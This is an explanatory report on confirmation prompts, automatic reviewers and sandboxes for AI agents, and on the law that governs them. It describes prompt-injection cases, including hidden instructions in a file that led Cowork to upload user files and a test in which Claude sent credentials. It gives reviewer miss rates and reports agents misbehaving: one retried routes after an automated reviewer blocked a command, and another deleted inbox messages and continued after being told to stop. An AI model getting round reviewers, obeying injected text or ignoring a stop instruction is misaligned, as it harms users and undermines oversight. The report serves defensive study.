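Long before AI agents, security researchers measured how people respond to browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Firefox users ignored 7.2 per cent of malware warnings and 9.1 per cent of phishing warnings, while Chrome users ignored 23.2 and 18.0 per cent. People therefore heeded most of these warnings, which surprised researchers who thought that everybody clicks through.

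Users ignored warnings about a site's security certificate more often, continuing past 33.0 per cent of them in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. These warnings often appeared on harmless sites whose owners had made a mistake, so ignoring one was less reckless than ignoring a malware warning. The browsers also presented the warnings differently, and Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, so some of its users saw fewer repeats.

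For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17 per cent paid attention to the list of permissions that phones then displayed before installing an app. Just 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

An agent's request for confirmation resembles the Android permission list more than the malware warning. A malware warning is rare, interrupts the user and recommends leaving. The permission list appeared at every installation, after the user had already decided to get the app, and the right answer was nearly always to continue. Likewise, when an agent asks to save an electricity bill that the user has just requested, the user has already decided and the right answer is nearly always yes. It would be a mistake to expect requests that appear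 several times in every task to match the 77 to 93 per cent success of malware warnings.

Agent prompts have one advantage over phone permissions: users of a browser agent know what they asked for and can recognise the wrong recipient or amount, whereas a phone owner in 2012 could hardly judge why a game needed to read the phone's status. Yan's participants, who saw a plain description of each action, did much better than Android users, only 17 per cent of whom looked at permissions at all. The comparison is rough because Yan's study counted refusals and the Android study measured attention.

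Brain imaging has shown that people quickly habituate to repeated warnings, meaning their brains respond less to them. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that. This drop doesn't establish that people will make worse decisions, because a familiar picture may take less effort to recognise.

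In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking in the laboratory to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, participants saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their own phones. Over three weeks, they became markedly less likely to heed the warnings.

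The overnight recovery matters for household use. In the extended version of the electricity errand, the agent should ask the user at five points. A person who runs two such errands a week would take five weeks to answer the 50 requests that some of Anthropic's testers answered in one session, with many nights' rest in between. The 5 per cent refusal rate from late in those sessions is therefore probably too low for this person. It may be about right for somebody who has an agent work through a crowded inbox every morning and approves each reply.

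### Requests repeated until somebody agrees

Some people approve a request they distrust because they want the requests to stop. Attackers exploit this when they have a stolen password but still need its owner to approve the sign-in on a phone. They try to sign in repeatedly, and each attempt sends the owner a new request. Security staff call this attack push bombing or MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue.

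In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber by repeatedly trying to sign in with a contractor's password, according to the company. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor didn't accept at first, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted one. The phone approvals that some companies propose for agents have the same weakness if anyone can trigger them without limit.

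The case shows why a test with a single planted request can overstate protection. If a person refuses a bad request with probability q, and their answers are independent, the chance that they refuse it n times in a row is qⁿ. If q is the 59.6 per cent that Yan measured, the chance of refusing three times is 21 per cent. Real answers aren't independent, because a person who refused for a good reason will often refuse again, while one who is getting annoyed may give in sooner.

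An agent can create similar pressure even when no thief is involved. After a refusal, it may look for another route and ask again, and the task stays unfinished until the user agrees to something. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes retried like this after OpenAI's automated reviewer blocked a command. If an agent did the same with a person, that person would already have spent time on the first request and would still want the task done.

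### Habituation, fatigue, deference and trust

People can approve almost everything for quite different reasons, and each reason would leave different traces in the data.

| Explanation | What happens | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a familiar prompt weakens with each repetition | People catch fewer bad requests as similar prompts accumulate, even at a slow pace, and more after a break |
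| Approval fatigue | There are more requests than people are willing to review | People catch fewer on busy days and more when the number falls, whatever the prompts look like |
| Automation bias | People defer to the agent's proposal instead of checking it | People miss bad requests from the start, and catch more when they believe a person made the proposal |
| Reasonable trust | People check less because the agent is usually right | People still catch costly mistakes, and check more once the agent begins to make errors |

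A company could collect most of these data by planting harmless copies of bad requests at random moments in real sessions and following the same users for weeks. It would need to record how long each request stayed on the screen and how many had come before it. An independent reviewer would need to judge whether the other requests were good or bad. The users would have to agree to the experiment, and knowing about it might make them more careful.

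Existing studies give only partial evidence on how people respond to repeated prompts. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test fits both habituation and approval fatigue. It could also reflect trust that grew with each harmless request. That trust would have been premature, because even if all 50 earlier requests were harmless, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The many failures early in the session fit automation bias better, although they could also have happened because testers couldn't read the command.

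The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed say they read more closely when an agent is about to delete something, which is close to reasonable trust. The participants in the Python study behaved less reasonably. They became more alert after a visible failure, but they seem to have relaxed after a single correct task, which is poor evidence that an agent has become reliable.

When an agent's mistakes are rare and minor, reading every request takes more effort than it saves, so a user who trusts the agent and approves every request quickly may be acting reasonably. The danger is that the user will also approve the rare serious mistake, which may look just like a minor one on the screen.

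### Recall multiplied by rejection

The share of bad actions that confirmations stop is, as before, the agent's recall multiplied by the person's chance of rejecting. At Operator's recall of 92 per cent, and with a user who, purely for illustration, rejects 30 per cent of bad requests, the result is

0.92 × 0.3 ≈ 0.28.

Out of 100 bad actions, confirmations stop about 28. Eight go ahead because the agent never asks, and about 64 because it asks and the user approves.

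The rejection rates from the planted tests give a range of results:

| Chance that the person rejects a bad request | Where it comes from | Stopped at 92% recall | Stopped at perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan's participants, approving every action | 55% | 60% |
| 30% | Illustration | 28% | 30% |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 16% | 17% |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 13% | 14% |
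| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 5% |

Perfect recall would add at most five percentage points in any row, while raising the rejection rate from 13.6 to 30 per cent would add about 15. Developers have published much more about whether their agents ask than about how people answer, even though people's answers now appear to have far more room for improvement. None of the measured rates is close to the 98 per cent that OpenAI's risk claim for Operator would require.

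These products are rough guides because they combine one company's test of an agent with other people's responses to different requests. They may be too low for a household, because the mistakes that prompt an agent to ask are perhaps the more obvious ones, and a user is more likely to spot a $900 payment to a stranger than a programmer is to spot a dangerous line among fifty commands. They may be too high on a hostile page, because the text that misleads the agent can also end up in the question it asks the user.

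The choice of rate also affects whether an agent should ask. In the earlier example of the $200 purchase, asking breaks even if the user catches a quarter of the mistakes. It would therefore be worth asking people who respond like Yan's participants, but not people who respond like Anthropic's testers.

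## Ways to ask less often and more clearly

Even an agent that asked for confirmation every time it should would stop only a few more bad actions, because people approve so many of them. Developers can also make the agent ask less often, in the hope that people will read the remaining requests, or make each request easier to judge.

### Making actions harmless

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the commands that Claude Code runs. The operating system lets those commands change files only in the current project's folder, and a separate program lets them connect only to approved sites. Claude runs commands within these limits without asking, and the user is asked only if it tries to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

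At that rate, 50 requests in a session would drop to eight. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than early on, so people might also answer better if they were asked less often. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and it doesn't measure whether they read the remaining requests more carefully.

The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's keys to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could alter the files that keep it confined. Anthropic notes that the sandbox for commands doesn't restrict Claude Code's built-in file tools or its connections to outside services, which run directly on the computer.

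Attackers can also steal data through an approved site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's upload service. Cowork needs to reach Anthropic, so the network limit allowed the upload, and the user's files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry someone else's key.

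A sandbox can help when the person has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee to confirm would probably have helped little, because the employee thought the task was genuine. A sandbox that restricted network access would have blocked the transfer even if the employee had approved it.

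The main drawback is maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new tool or site the agent needs. In the electricity errand, a sandbox could not prevent or fix a wrong phone number, because the supplier stores it on its own computers.

### Approving a plan, a group or a rule

A plan lets the user answer several questions at the start of the task, as in the older panel of Claude in Chrome. People reject 39 per cent of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they consider them. But Anthropic still has Claude ask about sensitive steps such as downloads, so a plan replaces only the routine questions, and the user has to approve the plan as well. A plan also can't cover surprises, such as a page that requires a date of birth.

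When an agent groups several actions into one question, the user can miss a bad one. A separate tick box for each action would let the user reject the bad one and approve the rest.

A standing rule covers a whole category of actions. Yan had one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Questions during the simulated day fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but these participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who were asked about every action. The total time wasn't reliably lower once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

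Overly permissive rules explain few of the unrequested actions that went through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions. People who saw fewer questions gave worse answers. The two groups differed in other ways, so seeing fewer questions may not have caused the worse answers, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people will answer more carefully if they are asked less often.

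Reusing an approval within narrow limits is probably safer than setting a rule for a whole category. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only while the agent's tool and the details of its request stay within set bounds. An approval to email a bill to a flatmate could cover next month's bill to the same address, but the system would ask again if the recipient changed. "Always allow" has no such bounds, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises it for silently widening what the agent may do.

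### Undo in place of approval

When an action can be undone, the agent can act first and the person can check afterwards. Claude Code's automatic review skips edits inside the project's folder because, as Anthropic points out, the programmer can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) extends the idea to commands. When a reviewer blocks a command, the paper's software restores the state from before the command ran and tells the agent why it was blocked. One system in the comparison, YoloFS, has no approver and instead summarizes the changes after every command.

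Undo saves the most when there are many actions and mistakes cost little. Suppose an agent relabels 200 emails and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Asking about each email, at 50 cents a question, costs $100, while reversing the two mistakes at $5 each costs $10, provided that the user notices them. The agent therefore needs to list its changes and the user needs to read the list, which takes up some of the attention that undo was meant to save.

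Some actions, such as sending an email, have no built-in undo, but a delay can sometimes create one. A mail program can hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it. When a customer changes their contact number, an electricity supplier could keep the old number active for a day and text it a link to cancel the change. A browser agent can't rely on these delays, because only the mail program's developer or the supplier can build them.

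The ability to stop an agent is a poor substitute for a backup. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop. A backup of the inbox would have limited the damage whether or not the agent obeyed.

### Automatic review

Another approach is to let software decide which actions need a person's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent scrolls without asking because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user must approve every file upload because uploading is always irreversible. A click may be irreversible, so a model decides each time whether to ask.

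Claude in Chrome's automatic mode runs a safety check on every action instead of asking the user to approve each one. If a page persuaded Claude to send the user's electricity bill to an unknown address, the check should block the message. Claude might then save the bill without sending it, or ask the user who should receive it. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking permission for each step. Anthropic publishes the limits for Claude Code, which are three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

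According to Anthropic, the reviewing model in the Claude Code version, called auto mode, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attack. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

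Adding the slower stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more overreaching actions through. On its own, the fast stage would stop 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and miss 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones in Anthropic's test set. Together, the two stages stop 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and miss 17 per cent of overreaching ones.

| Test of auto mode | What the reviewer had to judge | Error rate |
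|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 actions | 0.4% blocked needlessly |
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to steal data | 1,000 actions | 5.7% missed |
| Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | Two sets of synthetic attacks | 7% missed |

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to everyday overreach, but it is based on only 52 actions, nine of which were missed, so the true rate for similar actions could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. It leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

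In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In the same way, a reviewer could mistake "sort out my electricity" for consent to a new tariff.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test aimed at exactly this weakness. Its 128 scenarios gave deliberately ambiguous permissions to Claude Code running the older model Sonnet 4.6, and auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81 per cent. Part of the reason is that some actions, such as edits inside the project, never reach the reviewing model. Even among actions that should have reached it, the miss rate was about 70 per cent. Users rarely write requests as vague as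 these on purpose, but many write them by accident.

### A fallible model or a tired person

Automatic review replaces human judgement with that of another model, which makes mistakes. Willison noted that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the planted commands. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

Few people do, however. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is review like that of Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6 per cent of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode missed. If the testers had also checked every command, the total caught would therefore have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

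Automatic review compares less favourably with more attentive people. In Yan's household tasks, a model that reviewed each action blocked about 54 per cent of unrequested actions, slightly less than people who approved every action themselves. The case for automatic review is therefore strong when it replaces a programmer on the fiftieth request of the afternoon, but weak when it replaces somebody who answers five questions a week about their own phone number and bills.

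Figures from live use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may prefer manual approval, which would widen the gap even if auto mode were no safer.

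Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 720 prompt injection attacks, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without review, so review could have stopped very few attacks. The effect of review is clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with Auto-review.

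An attacker who finds an action that a shared reviewer wrongly allows can use the same trick on every customer until the developer fixes the flaw, whereas tired people miss different things at different times.

Review works best when it is used to select which actions a person is asked about. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them bad, and the reviewer has Anthropic's error rates, stopping 0.4 per cent of good actions and missing 17 per cent of bad ones. It would stop about eight bad actions and four good ones, and let about two bad ones through. If the user were asked about each stopped action, they would answer 12 questions instead of 1,000, and two-thirds would concern a real problem. People seem to be better at catching bad requests when these are common, so the user might judge these 12 more accurately than 12 picked from the original 1,000.

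Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A drawback in the browser is that automatic review uses up more of the customer's usage limit. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* still described screening by risk as an academic idea. By mid-November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

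Some enthusiastic customers still make certain decisions themselves. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each step himself when working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A household could reasonably make the same exception for email.

### What the question should show

Many approval questions give people little information with which to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that some products ask only whether to allow the action, and that most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line.

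Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured the effect of better information. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't spot the problem from the request alone.

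The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
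| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the exact words of the user's original instruction and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, linked to the steps that supported it. The user had to decide whether sending the file broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since after adjustment the difference ranged from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Both fuller screens were much more tiring than the short description. Half of all requests were bad, so people had far more reason to be suspicious than they would at home.

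The earlier rule for when to ask shows where the extra reading time pays off. Let the chance of a bad action be 1 per cent, and let the short question cost the user 50 cents. The fullest screen takes about twice as long, so it costs about $1.02, but it raises the share of bad requests caught from 45 to 75.8 per cent. The extra 52 cents is worth spending when

0.01 × (0.758 − 0.45) × L > $0.52,

which means a possible loss L of more than about $170. Below that a short question is better, if the action needs a question at all. This leaves out the cost of refusing good requests, which also rose slightly.

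A consequence statement helps only if it is true. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to produce the statements detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test. For each violation it missed, a real user would have seen a clear, well-organised screen without the crucial fact.

For the electricity errand, a vague question might read:

> Submit this form on BrightGrid's website? Yes / No

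A specific one could read:

> **Change the contact number on your BrightGrid account?**
> From: 555 0199
> To: **555 0142**
> Site: brightgrid.example
> You asked: "Change my contact number to 555 0142."
> BrightGrid will also send your sign-in codes to the new number.
> Change number / Keep old number

A user can answer the specific question by comparing two numbers on the same screen. The browser should take the address and the numbers from the page and the form, and the quotation from the user's message, so the agent doesn't write any of them. Misleading text can still reach an approval dialog, because much of what it displays comes from pages and files that other people wrote. The line about sign-in codes is the hardest to produce automatically, since the software has to know how the supplier uses the number.

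### Tying the approval to the action

Even after asking a clear question, an agent may do something the user didn't approve, because the page may reload, move its buttons or change a field between the agent's question and its click. An approval should therefore cover only the action the user saw.

For a single click, OpenAI's sample code for the parcel-pickup page checks the control twice and stops with an error if the second check finds that it has moved. OpenAI similarly advises that software offering the model a fixed list of choices should discard them when the page changes.

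This check covers the control's position but not the form's contents. On BrightGrid's page, a script could leave the "Save" button in place and change the number above it, and the check would still allow the click. A stronger version would record the site, the account and the new number when the user approves, read them again just before the click, and ask again if any had changed. It shouldn't record the whole page, because a rotating advertisement would then cancel the approval every few seconds and the agent would have to ask again.

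The effects of a script are harder to fix in advance. Another OpenAI sample prints the exact script the model has written and runs it only if the person types "yes". But a script can read a page and choose its next step from what it finds there, so the same approved text can have different effects. OpenAI wrote the sample for developers, and few household users could judge the script.

### Changing the look or requiring attention

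People respond less to a warning they have seen many times, so designers have tried varying its appearance. In brain-scanning experiments by Anderson and colleagues, people's attention to warnings faded much more slowly when the design changed. Vance and colleagues found the same over a working week, and in their three-week test on phones, people who saw varied permission warnings continued to heed them more often. These studies tested security warnings and app permission requests, so the size of the benefit for agents is unknown. Variation may also make fraudulent imitations easier to believe, because users get used to questions that look different each time.

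A stricter design blocks the "yes" button until the person has dealt with the important field. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) got people used to a dialog in which one field never mattered, then put critical information in that field. People who had to attend to the field before continuing were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision than people with an ordinary dialog.

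An agent could ask the user to type the last four digits of the new phone number. This would be a real check only if the user typed them from memory, since a user copying them from the screen would have looked at the number but could just as easily copy an attacker's digits. Typing also takes several seconds, and users would soon do it by reflex if every download required it, so it suits the one or two steps that could lock the user out or lose a large sum.

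### Three designs for the electricity errand

The extended errand, in which the agent also emails the bill to a flatmate, takes about ten actions.

| Design | When the user gets a question | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | Opening the site, entering the password, entering the code, opening the billing page, saving the bill, opening the contact page, typing the number, saving the change, drafting the email, sending it | 10 |
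| Ask at sensitive steps | Password, code, download, change of number, email | 5 |
| Plan first, then one grouped question | The plan, the code, and a final question about the number and the email | 3 |

In the third design, the plan names the site, the bill, the new number and the flatmate, so approving it can cover the sign-in and the download. The agent then fills in the contact form and drafts the email, but doesn't submit the form or send the email until the user answers the final question. If the agent got approval for a plan and still asked at all five sensitive steps, the number of questions would rise to six.

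At two errands a week, a user would reach 50 questions in two and a half weeks with the first design, five weeks with the second and more than eight with the third. The drawback of the third design is that if the agent skips the last question, the wrong number and the misdirected email both go through. In the second design, an agent that skipped one question would usually still ask the other. The software itself should therefore block the "Save" and "Send" buttons until the user approves, and the question should show the number and the email address separately so that the user can accept one and refuse the other.

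## What law and official guidance require

No general rule in the European Union or the United States sets how many questions an agent must ask during the electricity errand. The binding rules that matter most to a household cover payments, computer access and contracts, and lawmakers wrote most of them before browser agents existed. Newer rules on human oversight of AI are voluntary, cover other uses or don't yet apply.

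| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Law, but this duty starts in December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| EU strong customer authentication | In force | Online payments and access to payment accounts |
| US Regulation E | In force | Who bears the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Agents that conclude contracts for consumers |
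| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary | Security and identity of agents |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

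The article doesn't generally require a person to approve actions in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider might comply with good monitoring and a stop button, but these can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

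People who are aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider could warn about over-reliance in the manual without checking whether the warning helps anyone catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. Claude Code's permission requests would do well on a checklist because the user sees each command and can refuse it, but in Anthropic's experiment 86 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command.

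Most consumer browser agents probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. The high-risk uses include certain systems in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. They also include safety components of the electricity supply, but not fetching an electricity bill. An employer who used the same agent to rank job applicants could bring it under the high-risk rules and might take on the provider's duties. A person using an agent for private purposes isn't a "deployer" under the Act and has no oversight duties.

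EU lawmakers have also postponed the start of this duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

### A proposed right to choose when the agent asks

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, comes much closer to what a household would recognise as a confirmation. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would make the consumer choose, on first using an agent that can conclude contracts, between three settings:

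- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a price limit.
- The agent concludes contracts without confirmation.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. An agent that asks for confirmation would first have to show key information about the contract. A consumer who chose full autonomy for the agent would keep the usual consumer rights.

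Confirmation would be compulsory in one case, when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a deal or has another conflict of interest with the seller. The agent would have to disclose this and ask the user to confirm. PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul* likewise describes approval of individual purchases in such cases. The rule makes sense because a paid recommendation can be bad for the user even when the agent makes no mistake and no attacker is involved, so better models wouldn't remove the need for it.

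Article 26 concerns contracts, so it would cover a switch to a new electricity tariff but not a download or a change of contact number. It also excludes financial services. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a general ban in the proposal on interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. This ban may apply more widely than Article 26, and might cover an approval screen that makes "Always allow" prominent and hides the option to refuse.

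Letting consumers choose a setting doesn't ensure they will read the questions that follow. Yan's participants mostly chose to have the agent ask, then approved most of the actions they had never requested. The proposal could also change considerably. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law entered into force.

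### Paying through an agent in the European Union

EU payment law already requires something close to a well-designed confirmation. Under the second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a bank must normally use strong customer authentication when a customer pays online or opens a payment account. The customer must give at least two independent proofs of different kinds: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint).

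For online payments, the authentication must also "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee". The bank shows the customer both details, and the customer's approval produces a code that works only for that payment. If either detail changes afterwards, the code becomes invalid.

Suppose the agent starts a payment of €84.10 to BrightGrid. The bank's app shows the company's name and the amount on the user's phone, and the user approves with a fingerprint. If a malicious page then makes the agent try to send €900 to someone else, the agent can't reuse that approval. The bank supplies the details on the screen, so the agent can't misdescribe the payment. A user who doesn't read the screen can still approve the wrong payee. If the agent controls the phone or can access both proofs, the proofs are no longer independent in practice.

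An agent working overnight usually has to stop and wait for the user to authenticate a payment. Banks may skip authentication in some cases, including certain payments of up to €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to payees on a trusted list. The user has to authenticate when adding a company to that list. If BrightGrid is on it, a hijacked agent might overpay BrightGrid without a further check, but it couldn't use that exemption to pay anyone who isn't on the list.

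The duty falls on banks and other payment companies, and the agent's developer can't waive it. If a bank skips the check, it generally can't make the customer bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. A payment is a harder case when the agent misled the user into authenticating it, because the bank will usually treat it as authorised.

### Paying through an agent in the United States

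The United States has no general federal equivalent of strong customer authentication. Its main rule for payments from household bank accounts, Regulation E, mostly determines who bears the loss after an unauthorized payment. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft normally owes no more than $50.

That protection applies only to unauthorised transfers. An older edition of the rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that bring the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Access devices include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer, according to *§ 1005.2 Definitions*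 from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that a user who gives an agent credentials for making payments is generally responsible to the bank for the agent's payments, even those the user didn't intend. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay BrightGrid $84.10 and it pays $841. The user can ask BrightGrid for a refund, but has a weak claim against the bank. Ending this responsibility requires notifying the bank, not just telling the agent to stop making payments.

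It is less clear how the exception applies when a password manager fills in the login or the user types the password during a handover, because the agent never receives the password. A court could view the transfer in two ways, neither of which helps a user whose agent made a mistake. If it treats the agent as the user's tool, the user made the transfer. If it decides that the developer made the transfer, the bank can argue that the user furnished the access.

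A user whose agent made a transfer because of a prompt injection has a better argument that the transfer was unauthorised. Official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud. The bank could reply that the attacker never had the device and only misled an agent that the user had given access to the account.

Other lawyers and the banks are less certain than Goodwin. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) considers it unclear how existing consumer protection rules apply to payments by agents. As a trade group for banks, it has an interest in rules that limit what its members must refund.

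### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to decide in advance where an agent must stop for a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends checkpoints for unusual behaviour and for limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price.

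These criteria are close to the ones OpenAI used for Operator. The framework goes further by recognising that human oversight can fail. It recommends that organisations train the people who approve actions and audit whether their oversight works. A company could run such an audit with planted requests. The framework is voluntary, so a company does not break the law by skipping the audit.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards that companies often adopt even when the law doesn't require them to. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents against threats such as prompt injection. In February, another NIST centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. One topic is how to link an agent's identity to the person who approved its action, which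 is also an aim of the technical standards for signed requests and delegated access. Both documents are meant to gather evidence and set out questions, so neither gives households a rule to rely on.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection entirely, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do. This advice supports placing restrictions outside the model, such as a sandbox or a narrow access token, rather than relying on the model to detect an attack.

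The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, issued guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does, much as it would be for an employee. The guidance is not itself law, but the consumer rules it explains are binding. It fits BrightGrid's own customer-service agent well, but less well when the customer uses an agent built by another company.

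### Amazon, Perplexity and the site's permission

A customer who lets an agent into a signed-in account has agreed to its access, but the website may not have. Amazon is suing Perplexity over this kind of access, since the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in customers' Amazon accounts.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about agents on its site. Amazon sued in November, arguing in its complaint that it made no difference that the "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

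Perplexity argued that Comet is software acting on the user's instructions, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It also questioned Amazon's motives, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells that advertising and has its own agents, while Perplexity needs access to shops for its product to be useful.

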